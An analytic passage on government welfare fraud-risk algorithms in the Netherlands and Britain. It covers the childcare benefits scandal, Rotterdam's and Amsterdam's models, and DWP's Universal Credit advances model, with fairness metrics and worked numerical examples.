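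*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study of old case files, suggests how often this might have happened. It sampled 600 childcare claims that the model had selected. The office had requested information in 448 of these cases and received no reply, or an incomplete one, in 221. It had sent a reminder in only 71 of the 221. The study deliberately sampled claims with different outcomes, so the proportions may not hold for all selected claims, but they show that missing or incomplete replies were common. If people with poor Dutch replied less often, the model would have learned to treat them as riskier even when their claims were correct.

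The office cut or stopped 60% to 70% of the claims that the model selected. That hit rate includes an unknown number of cases in which only the paperwork was wrong.

### What happened to the families

Selection did not automatically lead to an accusation. A caseworker, who saw neither the score nor the reasons for it, decided whether the claim met the legal requirements. Meanwhile, a new applicant waited for the first payment, sometimes for months. A family already receiving the benefit kept getting the old amount, and the office withheld only the requested increase. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that selection led to the suspension of benefits, which is accurate for new claims but not for existing ones.

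The severe losses came from the rules that the office applied next. It read the law as all or nothing, so a family could lose its entire benefit over a missing signature or a small shortfall in its own contribution. For example, a hypothetical family with childcare costs of €12,000 and a 90% benefit would receive €10,800 and have to pay the remaining €1,200. If it paid only €1,000, the office could apply a proportionate rule, recognise costs of €11,800, reduce the benefit to €10,620 and recover €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would recover the full €10,800. This rule hit the poorest families hardest because they had received the most.

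According to Amnesty International, which relies on the parliamentary inquiry of 2020, the benefits office labelled people who owed more than €3,000 as having acted with intent or gross negligence, without looking at their cases. This label disqualified them from a payment plan. The state secretary responsible said at the time that it was unclear whether officials had ever followed the 2016 memo that recommended the €3,000 threshold. Families lost their homes and jobs, and some parents divorced. Many of those who asked what they had done wrong got no answer. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the strict reading of the law for years, until October 2019.

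### How much of the harm came from the model

The scandal began years before the model was introduced in 2013, and even afterwards officials often chose their targets in other ways. A special anti-fraud team investigated, as a group, the customers of childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud. In 2014 it classified 317 customers of one agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters, though inspectors had found no evidence. Almost all of them had dual citizenship. The model could not have singled them out by nationality, because it counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch.

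Officials also searched directly by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The anti-fraud team sometimes looked up risk scores to add information to a case, but the tax authority told the regulator that the scores did not determine which cases the team opened.

The model also appears to account for a minority of the victims. Over its lifetime it selected nearly 93,000 claims, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. (The usual estimate of wrongly accused parents is also 26,000, but that is a separate count.) The selected claims came from just over 80,000 people, and the agency that compensates victims of the scandal has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. Some of the 5,500 may have been harmed by a different check, and other people the model selected may have been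 harmed but never applied for compensation, so the figure is a rough guide to the model's share of the harm.

The 2024 study also examined whether the office treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. Staff compared 1,200 claims selected by the model with 1,200 that the office had picked in other ways, and two professors reviewed the work. The comparison showed no sign of harsher treatment. Caseworkers phoned the family or another party, such as a childcare provider, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. The comparison is weak for rent benefit, because the other claims had often been checked shortly before and needed little further work. Caseworkers also marked people more often for special handling in future if the model had selected them, although this rarely led to further checks.

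Even a perfect comparison of this kind would only measure what happened to people after selection, not whether the model had selected the right people. The model influenced who faced a severe system, and more of those people were poor or foreign than would be expected by chance. The repayment rules determined how much they owed after a mistake. A fairer model would still have ruined families under those rules, though different ones. Proportionate repayment rules would have led to far smaller debts, even with the same model.

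The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens examined only the use of nationality data and found discrimination. Amnesty International called the model racial profiling and asked the government to ban self-learning algorithms from decisions with serious consequences for people, but acknowledged that the model was only a small part of the scandal. The government replied that checking for Dutch citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this argument, since a model that gives non-citizens higher risk scores is sorting people by nationality.

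The parliamentary inquiry of 2020 examined the whole anti-fraud policy and concluded that it had violated basic principles of the rule of law. A second inquiry, in 2024, criticised the model more directly, finding that the office had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud, had not corrected for bias and had used indicators without statistical relevance. The ministry maintains that it kept only inputs that predicted errors. The second inquiry and the ministry could both be partly right, because an input can predict the results of past checks and still be of little use for predicting errors in claims that nobody checked.

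### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people, who must report any change in their finances or living situation. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank them by risk, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some investigations involved only bank statements or proof of address. In others, inspectors visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes. Even a small error could lead to a lower benefit, a demand for repayment or the loss of the benefit.

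Much more is known about this model than about most others, because Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to give journalists its model file and code. Lighthouse Reports published the investigation, a collaboration with WIRED, as *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), and the technical details in its *Methodology*. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally included it in the source code of some charts, without names or the outcomes of the welfare investigations.

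The model used 315 inputs. Some were facts such as age, gender, district and number of children, and others were caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance. The model combined the inputs with 500 decision trees. Each tree was a branching series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and the answers led to a number. A method called gradient boosting built the trees one after another and fitted each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The model added up the 500 numbers and converted the total to a score between 0 and 1. Because each question depended on the answers before it, the same trait could raise one person's score a lot and another's hardly at all.

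*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) lists the inputs by relative importance, on a scale where age, the most useful input, gets 100. The number of days since the city had imposed a Dutch language requirement gets about 15, the length of the current relationship 12, the mother's age at the birth of her first child 11, and being a woman 10. Each of these matters much less than age, but the model had about 20 inputs that concerned language alone.

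### What the training data taught it

The city trained the model on past investigations, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". A "yes" included unintentional breaches as well as deliberate ones. The city had chosen some people at random, some because of anonymous tips, and others as part of themed investigations, which might cover all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

About half the people in the training data had a violation on record, compared with about 21% of those the city had investigated at random. The training data therefore overstated how common violations were. This would do little harm to a ranking if it raised every score by the same proportion, but different groups can enter the data by different routes, so their scores may be inflated by different amounts.

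Lighthouse Reports explains this with the example of tips that are about women more often than men. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of both women and men on welfare break the rules, that 60% of tips are correct, and that a themed investigation finds violations at the ordinary rate of 20%.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated after a tip | 800 | 200 |
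| Violations found | 480 | 120 |
| Investigated in a themed check | 200 | 800 |
| Violations found | 40 | 160 |
| Violation rate in the training data | 52% | 28% |

A model fitted to these records would treat women as nearly twice as risky as men, though they break the rules equally often.

Adding random cases does not solve the problem. If the city also investigated 200 women and 200 men at random, it would find 40 violations in each group, and the recorded rates would be 47% for women and 27% for men. The analysts would have to use the random cases separately, or give each case a weight that reflects how likely the city was to investigate it. Rotterdam combined the different kinds of case in one dataset. Lighthouse Reports could not tell how each person had been selected, so it could not establish which groups this affected.

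The data also included only 52 people under 27. That age group made up about 7% of welfare recipients in Rotterdam, so a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880 of them. The 52 were probably not a random selection, but even if the city had picked them at random from a group with a true violation rate of 21%, the rate among them could easily have been anywhere from 10% to 32%. With 880 people, the range would have been about 18% to 24%.

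Yet the model gave its highest scores to young people. Their scores are unreliable because there were few of them, but this cannot explain the whole effect of age, because scores also fell steadily with each decade of age among older people, who were much better represented.

### Changing one trait at a time

The journalists ran two tests on each input to find out whether the model treated people differently because of a particular trait or because of other things that tend to go with it. In both, they counted a person as flagged if their score was in the top tenth of scores in the training data.

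The simple test compares real groups, such as the men and women in the data. If women score higher, that may be because they are younger on average or because more of them have children.

In the other test, the journalists made two copies of the entire dataset. They changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and left the rest of each person's record alone. They then scored both copies. Any difference must come from the model's use of gender, since nothing else has changed. A model passes if

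P(flagged | woman, C = c) = P(flagged | man, C = c)

where C stands for all the other characteristics, held at the same values c.

| Trait | Comparing real people | Changing only that trait |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Share of flagged people almost 1.7 times share of the data | About 1.09 times as many flags as expected, with one child |
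| Not having met the language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely, compared with having met it 720 days earlier |

The two tests can disagree in either direction. Parents were heavily over-represented among the people flagged, mostly because of traits that often accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship, and only slightly because of parenthood itself. The gap between men and women, by contrast, grew when only gender changed, because women's other characteristics, perhaps better Dutch, had partly offset the penalty for being a woman.

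Changing all the Dutch proficiency inputs together had a larger effect. The model flagged people 2.22 times as often when the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor as when they set it to good. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

The team then built profiles by changing several traits at once, based partly on interviews with people who had been investigated. A single mother with money problems was almost three times as likely to be flagged as a man with the opposite traits, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man. When the journalists gave everyone in the data the migrant mother's traits, more than 26% scored above the threshold, compared with 10% in the original data.

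These tests show how the model responds when one trait changes, but they cannot directly test a trait that is not an input. The model had no input for ethnicity, so it would have passed a test for ethnicity no matter how much weight it gave to language, which can be a proxy for it. Some inputs also have to change together. For example, a person with no children cannot have a youngest child aged three. The team found more than 130 such rules in the city's code and data. Even with those rules in place, the copies included people who would rarely appear in practice, such as parents over 60 with small children.

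### Accuracy and what the tests could not show

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found that the model was 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If this refers to the hit rate, and random checks find violations in 21% of cases, a thousand investigations using the model would uncover about 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 people would have done nothing wrong. The gain is small for such an intrusive system, and it is uncertain because the city's test cases may have come from the same mixture as the training data.

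The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell reviewed a chart of the model's performance for Lighthouse Reports and called it "essentially random guessing". The chart plots the share of violators the model catches against the share of innocent people it flags, at every cut-off. The curve was only slightly above the line for random selection. Her description is harsher than the city's figure, but the two are compatible, because a model can rank most people poorly and still do somewhat better than chance at the very top of the list.

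The journalists could not check whether the model was equally accurate for different groups, because they did not have data on who had broken the rules. If young women did break the rules more often, a good model would give them higher scores. Without that data, nobody outside the city could compare the false positive rates for women and men, or see whether women and men with the same score had broken the rules equally often.

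The training data was also the only population on which the team could run the model. Scores in it were higher than among welfare recipients generally, so the cut-off for the top tenth was too high for the city as a whole. At a lower cut-off that the team estimated for the real population, nearly half of the people with the migrant mother's traits would have been flagged. The team repeated its tests on an artificial dataset with similar statistics and mostly got similar results. The top tenth of 30,000 people is about 3,000, but the city investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. The tests therefore measure the chance of a high score, which didn't always lead to an investigation.

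### Whether Rotterdam's model had a feedback loop

The city retrained the model every year on new data. It told Lighthouse Reports that until 2021 it had invited people for interviews based on a random sample, a themed investigation or the model's score, and the results of all three went into the training data. A feedback loop was therefore possible, as it was in the childcare benefits office.

Nobody has measured the feedback loop's effect. Lighthouse Reports suspected that biased data would reinforce itself, but it had only the model from 2020–21 and no record of how each person had come to be in the data. Measuring the effect would require refitting the model without the cases that earlier versions had selected, then comparing the original and refitted models' rankings with the results of the random checks. The city had the data for this, at least in principle.

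The data included only 52 people under 27, which is weak evidence that the feedback loop did little to produce the high scores for that age group. If earlier versions of the model had also given them high scores, and the city had added those investigations to the data, there should have been many more than 52. Perhaps the earlier versions treated young people differently, few of the model's own selections had reached the data, or the city had some other reason not to investigate people of that age.

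The city had written code to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but confirmed that it had not used the code. The city changed the model's inputs four times. It suspended the system in 2021, after its own assessments found bias that it could not remove. By then it had decided that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background.

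The last revision removed gender, the language inputs and the inputs on psychological and physical problems. According to van Schie and colleagues, it kept the number of children, the length of the current relationship and the mother's age when her first child was born. Because the last of these describes mothers, a model could still use it to tell many women from men. Van Schie and colleagues also point out that the inputs barely covered how much money a person received or whether they met the conditions for it.

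## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

In 2019, while Rotterdam was still ranking its welfare recipients by risk, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that officials hoped would be fairer than the city's own caseworkers. It would score new welfare applications rather than people already receiving welfare.

Ordinarily, a caseworker reads each application and sends the doubtful ones to the city's investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, gave for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city intended Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with more of them ending in rejection, and no bias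 against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

### The model and its training data

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. Staff can see how much each input raised or lowered a score, which is hard to do with Rotterdam's 500 trees. Smart Check had 15 inputs, among them the applicant's assets, earlier welfare claims and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

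The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in its Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer checked whether the flag was justified, a second carried out the investigation, and an employee of another department made the decision.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labeled "investigation worthy". In the ordinary process, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The training data therefore contained little information about the routine applications that make up most of the intake.

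### The first test

Officials decided to judge fairness by the false positive share, so that the burden of pointless investigations would fall equally on each group. They thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

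The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

### Why the fairness measures disagree

Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results for the two nationality groups:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
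| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The figures themselves show why the false discovery rate is worse for Dutch applicants when the other measures are worse for non-Dutch ones. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group with nothing wrong:

non-Dutch: 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40.3%, so 59.7% were worth investigating

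Dutch: 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53.0%, so 47.0% were worth investigating

For 1,000 applicants in each group, rounded to whole people, this gives:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 597 | 470 |
| Nothing wrong | 403 | 530 |
| Flagged and worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged with nothing wrong | 177 | 137 |
| Worth investigating but missed | 243 | 261 |

A larger share of non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating, so flags on them were more likely to be right. This gave them a lower false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. But among applicants with nothing wrong, the model flagged 177 of 403 who were non-Dutch (44%), compared with 137 of 530 who were Dutch (26%).

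If caseworkers did mislabel some non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between 60% and 47% is not real. Both shares are far above 7%, so they cannot come from a typical group of applicants.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Many accounts of Smart Check mention a mathematical proof that no algorithm can be fair in every sense. There are several such results. The simplest comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, who studied scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Let p be the share of a group worth investigating, and let the false negative rate be the share of those people whom the model misses. For any group and any way of flagging people,

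false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − false negative rate)

where FDR is the false discovery rate. For Amsterdam's non-Dutch applicants the right-hand side is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or 44%, and for Dutch applicants it is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or 26%. If two groups have the same false discovery rate but different values of p, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal, unless the model makes no false flags at all. An agency can equalise one of the two error rates, but then the other must differ.

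Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability that something is wrong in every group, people with nothing wrong should have the same average score in every group, and so should people with something wrong. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same value of p. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those cases. The proof also covers human judgement, so Amsterdam's caseworkers face the same limit.

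The theorems rule out complete equality on every measure at once. They do not show that narrowing one gap must widen another, although Lighthouse Reports calls such a result "mathematically guaranteed" when the true rates differ. A simple example contradicts this. Suppose the city had cancelled one in five flags on non-Dutch applicants by lot:

- Their false positive share would fall from 17.7% to 14.1%, close to the Dutch 13.7%.
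- The gap in false positive rates would shrink from 18 points to 9, and the gap in flagging from 18 points to 8.
- Their false discovery rate would stay at 33.3%, because a lottery removes right and wrong flags in the same proportion.

No gap in the published figures would widen, but there would be about 71 more missed cases per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. The city could also hardly have run a lottery that openly sorted people by nationality. Still, not every correction moves a gap from one measure to another.

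The city's chosen measure also doesn't have to conflict with the one it rejected. If the model flagged 40% of each group and 35% of the flags were wrong, both groups would have a false positive share of 14% and a false discovery rate of 35%. But the groups' false positive rates would differ. Using the values of p above, 35% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong would be flagged, compared with 26% of Dutch ones.

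### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. It used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts when analysts fit the model. Among applicants labelled worth investigating, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among those labelled not worth investigating, it did the reverse.

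The standard formula, which Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, examine, works in the same direction:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) ÷ share of cases with both

In an invented set of 1,000 cases, 500 Western and 500 non-Western, 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western ones are labelled worth investigating, so half of all cases have that label. A non-Western case with the label gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.3 = 0.83, and a Western one gets (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.2 = 1.25. After weighting, each group counts as having 250 cases worth investigating, so the model no longer learns that one group is riskier.

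This worked on the old applications. The false positive shares became almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap, which the city had not looked for, also grew. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, because the team had corrected only for nationality. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

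Simulations by Ionescu and colleagues show why such results need care. They used 3,000 datasets with correct labels and two groups whose true rates differed. Reweighting narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but when the higher-rate group was a minority, about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more of that group's cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, so it would not have revealed this. Decision trees had almost no gap before reweighting, which created one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. The simulated models used group membership as an input, though, whereas Smart Check could respond to the weights only through features correlated with nationality.

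### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to be right. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

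### Why the correction did not carry over

The rise in investigations is the easier failure to explain. As in Rotterdam, the training data overstated how common problems were, so the scores were too high for an ordinary intake. If 7% of cases in that intake had problems, and the cases otherwise resembled the training data, a case scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of having a problem. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low, since the pilot produced many more false positives relative to missed cases. The city could test this by recalculating the results, including the gaps between groups, for any higher threshold, because every case above 0.56 went to enforcement staff.

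The reversed bias is harder to explain. A lower rate of wrongdoing among live applicants would, on its own, have produced a bias against non-Dutch applicants. If the test sample had the make-up implied by the published figures, equal false positive shares meant that non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong were more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, as in the 35% and 26% example above. In a live intake where 93% of both groups had nothing wrong, those same rates would give false positive shares of 32% for non-Dutch applicants and 25% for Dutch ones. The pilot showed the opposite, so either the live applicants with nothing wrong scored differently from those in the test, or investigators judged the flags differently, or the gap was partly chance.

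The results for men and women also suggest a change in the applicants or in how they were judged. The team never reweighted by gender, and after the correction the model still wrongly flagged men more often on the old applications. That gap reversed only in the pilot, so the weights alone cannot have reversed it. The weights may well have contributed to the nationality results. If the nationality gap in the training data came partly from whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, the correction would have tilted scores against Dutch applicants to offset a difference that did not exist among the pilot's applicants.

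The judging also changed, from experts rechecking old files in the first test to investigators dealing with real applicants in the pilot. A false positive is a flag that an investigator did not uphold, so if investigators upheld flags on non-Dutch applicants more readily, the model would appear biased against Dutch applicants. The published totals can't separate this effect from a real difference between the applicants.

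The small number of applicants also makes it harder to tell a real gap from chance. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men, it would have wrongly flagged 120 men and, at a rate 22% higher, 146 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of men, chance would produce a gap of 22% or more about one time in 200. Gaps would be much harder to judge for smaller groups, such as migrant women with children.

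Outsiders are unlikely to resolve this, because the city ran their tests on its own data, returned only totals, and could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases. It is also unclear what the city could compare the pilot with. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. Either way, the number of missed cases is uncertain, since the city knows only of those where an employee became suspicious without the model's help.

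### Officials and critics

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the project before any of these results came in. City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 and, after the council objected, reduced the number of inputs and stopped using age. In March 2022 the council still called for the experiment to end, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. In Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, the city lists Smart Check as an example of involving citizens but doesn't mention that the council had called for the experiment to end.

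Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that reweighting by migration background would not protect people who belonged to several groups at once, such as migrant women. Reducing the gap by migration background widened the gap for parents, which partly supports his warning. His main objection is that he doubts a city may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and this would apply even if every gap had closed. He has also asked why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

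Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, pointed out that stopping meant returning to caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Groot Wassink said that, politically, he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Bodaar, who had helped design the system, later ruled out using AI to assess welfare applicants.

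Berkers is right that Smart Check should be compared with the caseworkers rather than with perfection. But in the pilot it was not clearly more accurate or fairer than they were, and it sent more people to investigators. His argument better supports correcting the caseworkers' process than keeping the model.

City leaders had opposed a general ban on algorithms only weeks before the pilot ended. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local court of audit, the executive argued that a well-designed algorithm can reduce bias and that human bias is at least as hard to detect. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from 2024, describes how the city tries to prevent bias without the model. A second employee checks every decision, staff can take training on prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about their religion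 or origin. These steps don't test, as the city did in 2022, whether caseworkers wrongly flag some groups more often. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

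## Benefit checks in Britain, Sweden and France compared with random samples

Amsterdam compared its model with its own caseworkers, whose choices were also biased. Random checks are a better comparison because they show how common problems are among claimants in general. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) mixes randomly chosen cases with those its model flags, and it published a comparison of the two in July 2025. Benefit agencies in Sweden and France have also checked people at random, but their models still affected people with low incomes most.

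### How DWP checks requests for an advance

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people with low incomes. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment. Those who can't wait can ask for an advance, which DWP recovers from their later payments. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each.

DWP used to see applicants in person before paying. After it opened online applications, it received an estimated 100,000 fraudulent requests in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, as Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, recounts from National Audit Office (NAO) figures. DWP responded with stricter identity checks, data matching and a machine-learning model. The model works on each request before any money goes out:

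1. It calculates the probability that the request is fraudulent from the details of the Universal Credit claim.
2. If the probability is high, the system refers the request to a DWP employee. If no other fraud control picks it out either, DWP usually pays on the same day.
3. The employee reviews the evidence, sometimes asks the claimant for more, and approves or declines the advance.

A claimant who is refused an advance can ask again, and DWP decides the Universal Credit claim separately. When an employee approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day. That figure doesn't show how long the slowest approvals took, and it leaves out honest people whom an employee wrongly turned down.

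DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the government's register of algorithms. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the training data included past fraud referrals, so earlier controls had chosen at least some of the cases with a recorded outcome. DWP also retrains the model, which could create a feedback loop, but it withholds the description of its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's own selections were added to that data.

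### What the random sample measures

DWP's published fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes how DWP compares flagged requests with a random sample. DWP builds a stratified sample by randomly drawing requests from those the model rated low-risk and those it rated high-risk. Employees decide these requests in the usual way. DWP then divides the rejection rate for flagged requests by the rejection rate for the random sample. For 2024–25 the result was 2.9, which DWP rounds to "around 3 times more effective".

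The low-risk cases make this figure possible, since a hit rate alone cannot show whether a model beats chance.

DWP does not make it entirely clear what the sample represents. It writes that the sample combines the two groups "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk and half low-risk, its rejection rate would be the average of the two groups' rates. That average is at least half the high-risk rate, so the ratio of the high-risk rate to the sample's rate could never exceed 2. DWP must therefore either weight the results or take the same percentage of each group, which would make the sample resemble all requests.

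If the sample does resemble all requests, the ratio also reveals how much the model misses:

share of rejectable requests that the model flags = 2.9 × share of all requests that it flags

DWP keeps the number of flags secret, but its age figures imply a maximum. The model flagged people aged 66 and over 49.24 times as often as people aged 35 to 44. It cannot have flagged more than 100% of the older group, so it flagged at most about 2% of the younger one. People aged 35 to 44 made the most requests, and no other sizeable age group was flagged at more than 2.8 times their rate. The model therefore flagged fewer than 4% of all requests, and caught at most about 12% of those that an employee would have rejected.

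The hit rate depends on where below 4% the true figure lies. Employees rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, or some 2,300 a year. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of people scored at around a million a year. On those figures:

| Share of requests flagged | Flags a year | Hit rate | Share of rejectable requests caught |
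|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 12% | 6% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 23% | 3% |

The model would have to flag fewer than 0.5% of requests for most of its flags to be right. It would then catch little more than 1% of the requests that should be rejected, though DWP's other controls may stop some of the rest.

DWP has not said how many requests the random sample contains, and it gives no margin of error for the ratio of 2.9. If employees had rejected 30 of 1,000 random requests and 8.7% of flagged ones, the ratio would be 2.9, but chance alone could put the true value anywhere from about 2 to about 4. After a hearing in December 2025, DWP's most senior official, Sir Peter Schofield, wrote to MPs that the department had no formal random enquiry programme to measure what proportion of requests are fraudulent (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at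 the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). A large, representative sample would nearly provide that measurement, so the existing one is probably small.

DWP mixes the random cases with those the model chose, and does not show employees a risk rating or tell them which referrals came from the model. If they knew, they might look harder for fraud in those cases, which would inflate the ratio. The secrecy can't be perfect, since an employee can see that a claimant is 70.

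DWP also counts every flagged request as a correct referral if an employee declined it. If some people were refused because they could not produce a document in time, their cases count as fraud found, much as unanswered letters do in American tax audits.

### Who the model flags

The fairness assessment compares groups on how often the model flagged their requests and how often employees rejected the flagged ones (the hit rate). Both measures are ratios to a comparison group. The last column below is their product, the number of flagged requests that employees rejected per request scored, also relative to the comparison group.

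| Group | Compared with | Flagging rate | Hit rate | Flagged and rejected, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
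| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

People aged 66 and over made only 0.1% of the requests, so DWP advises caution about their figures. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more troubling because the model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags for them were correct little more than half as often.

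The figures for non-UK nationals show the same conflict between measures as in Amsterdam. A flag was about as likely to be right for a non-UK national as for a UK national, so the hit rates were equal. But the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so their false positive share was also about 2.3 times as high.

DWP calculated these comparisons from the requests the model had scored and the decisions on those it had flagged, without using the random sample. The random low-risk cases could show whether the model misses more fraud in some groups than in others, but DWP has not published that breakdown.

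DWP judged a group's result "good" if the two ratios pointed the same way, as they did for couples and for people who reported an illness. This test is weak because it ignores the size of the ratios. A flag on a couple was only a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person. If 2% of single claimants were flagged and 12% of those flags were right, 1.76% of single claimants would be wrongly flagged, compared with about 1.61% of couples. Couples would face mistaken checks almost as often as single people, although employees rejected their requests only a fifth as often.

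Neil Couling, who leads DWP's work on fraud, told MPs that the age gap arises because the model picks out legitimate claims by pensioners, who can normally get Universal Credit only if their partner is below pension age (Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). When committee member Sarah Olney pointed out that the over-referral began at 45, he replied that pensioners have partners of many ages. His explanation may account for the oldest claimants, but it fits the younger ones poorly because the model flagged couples less often than single people.

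He explained the nationality gap in a similar way, saying that some people from abroad try to claim without being entitled and that the model also flags residents who are entitled. DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce both gaps.

### The characteristics DWP could not test

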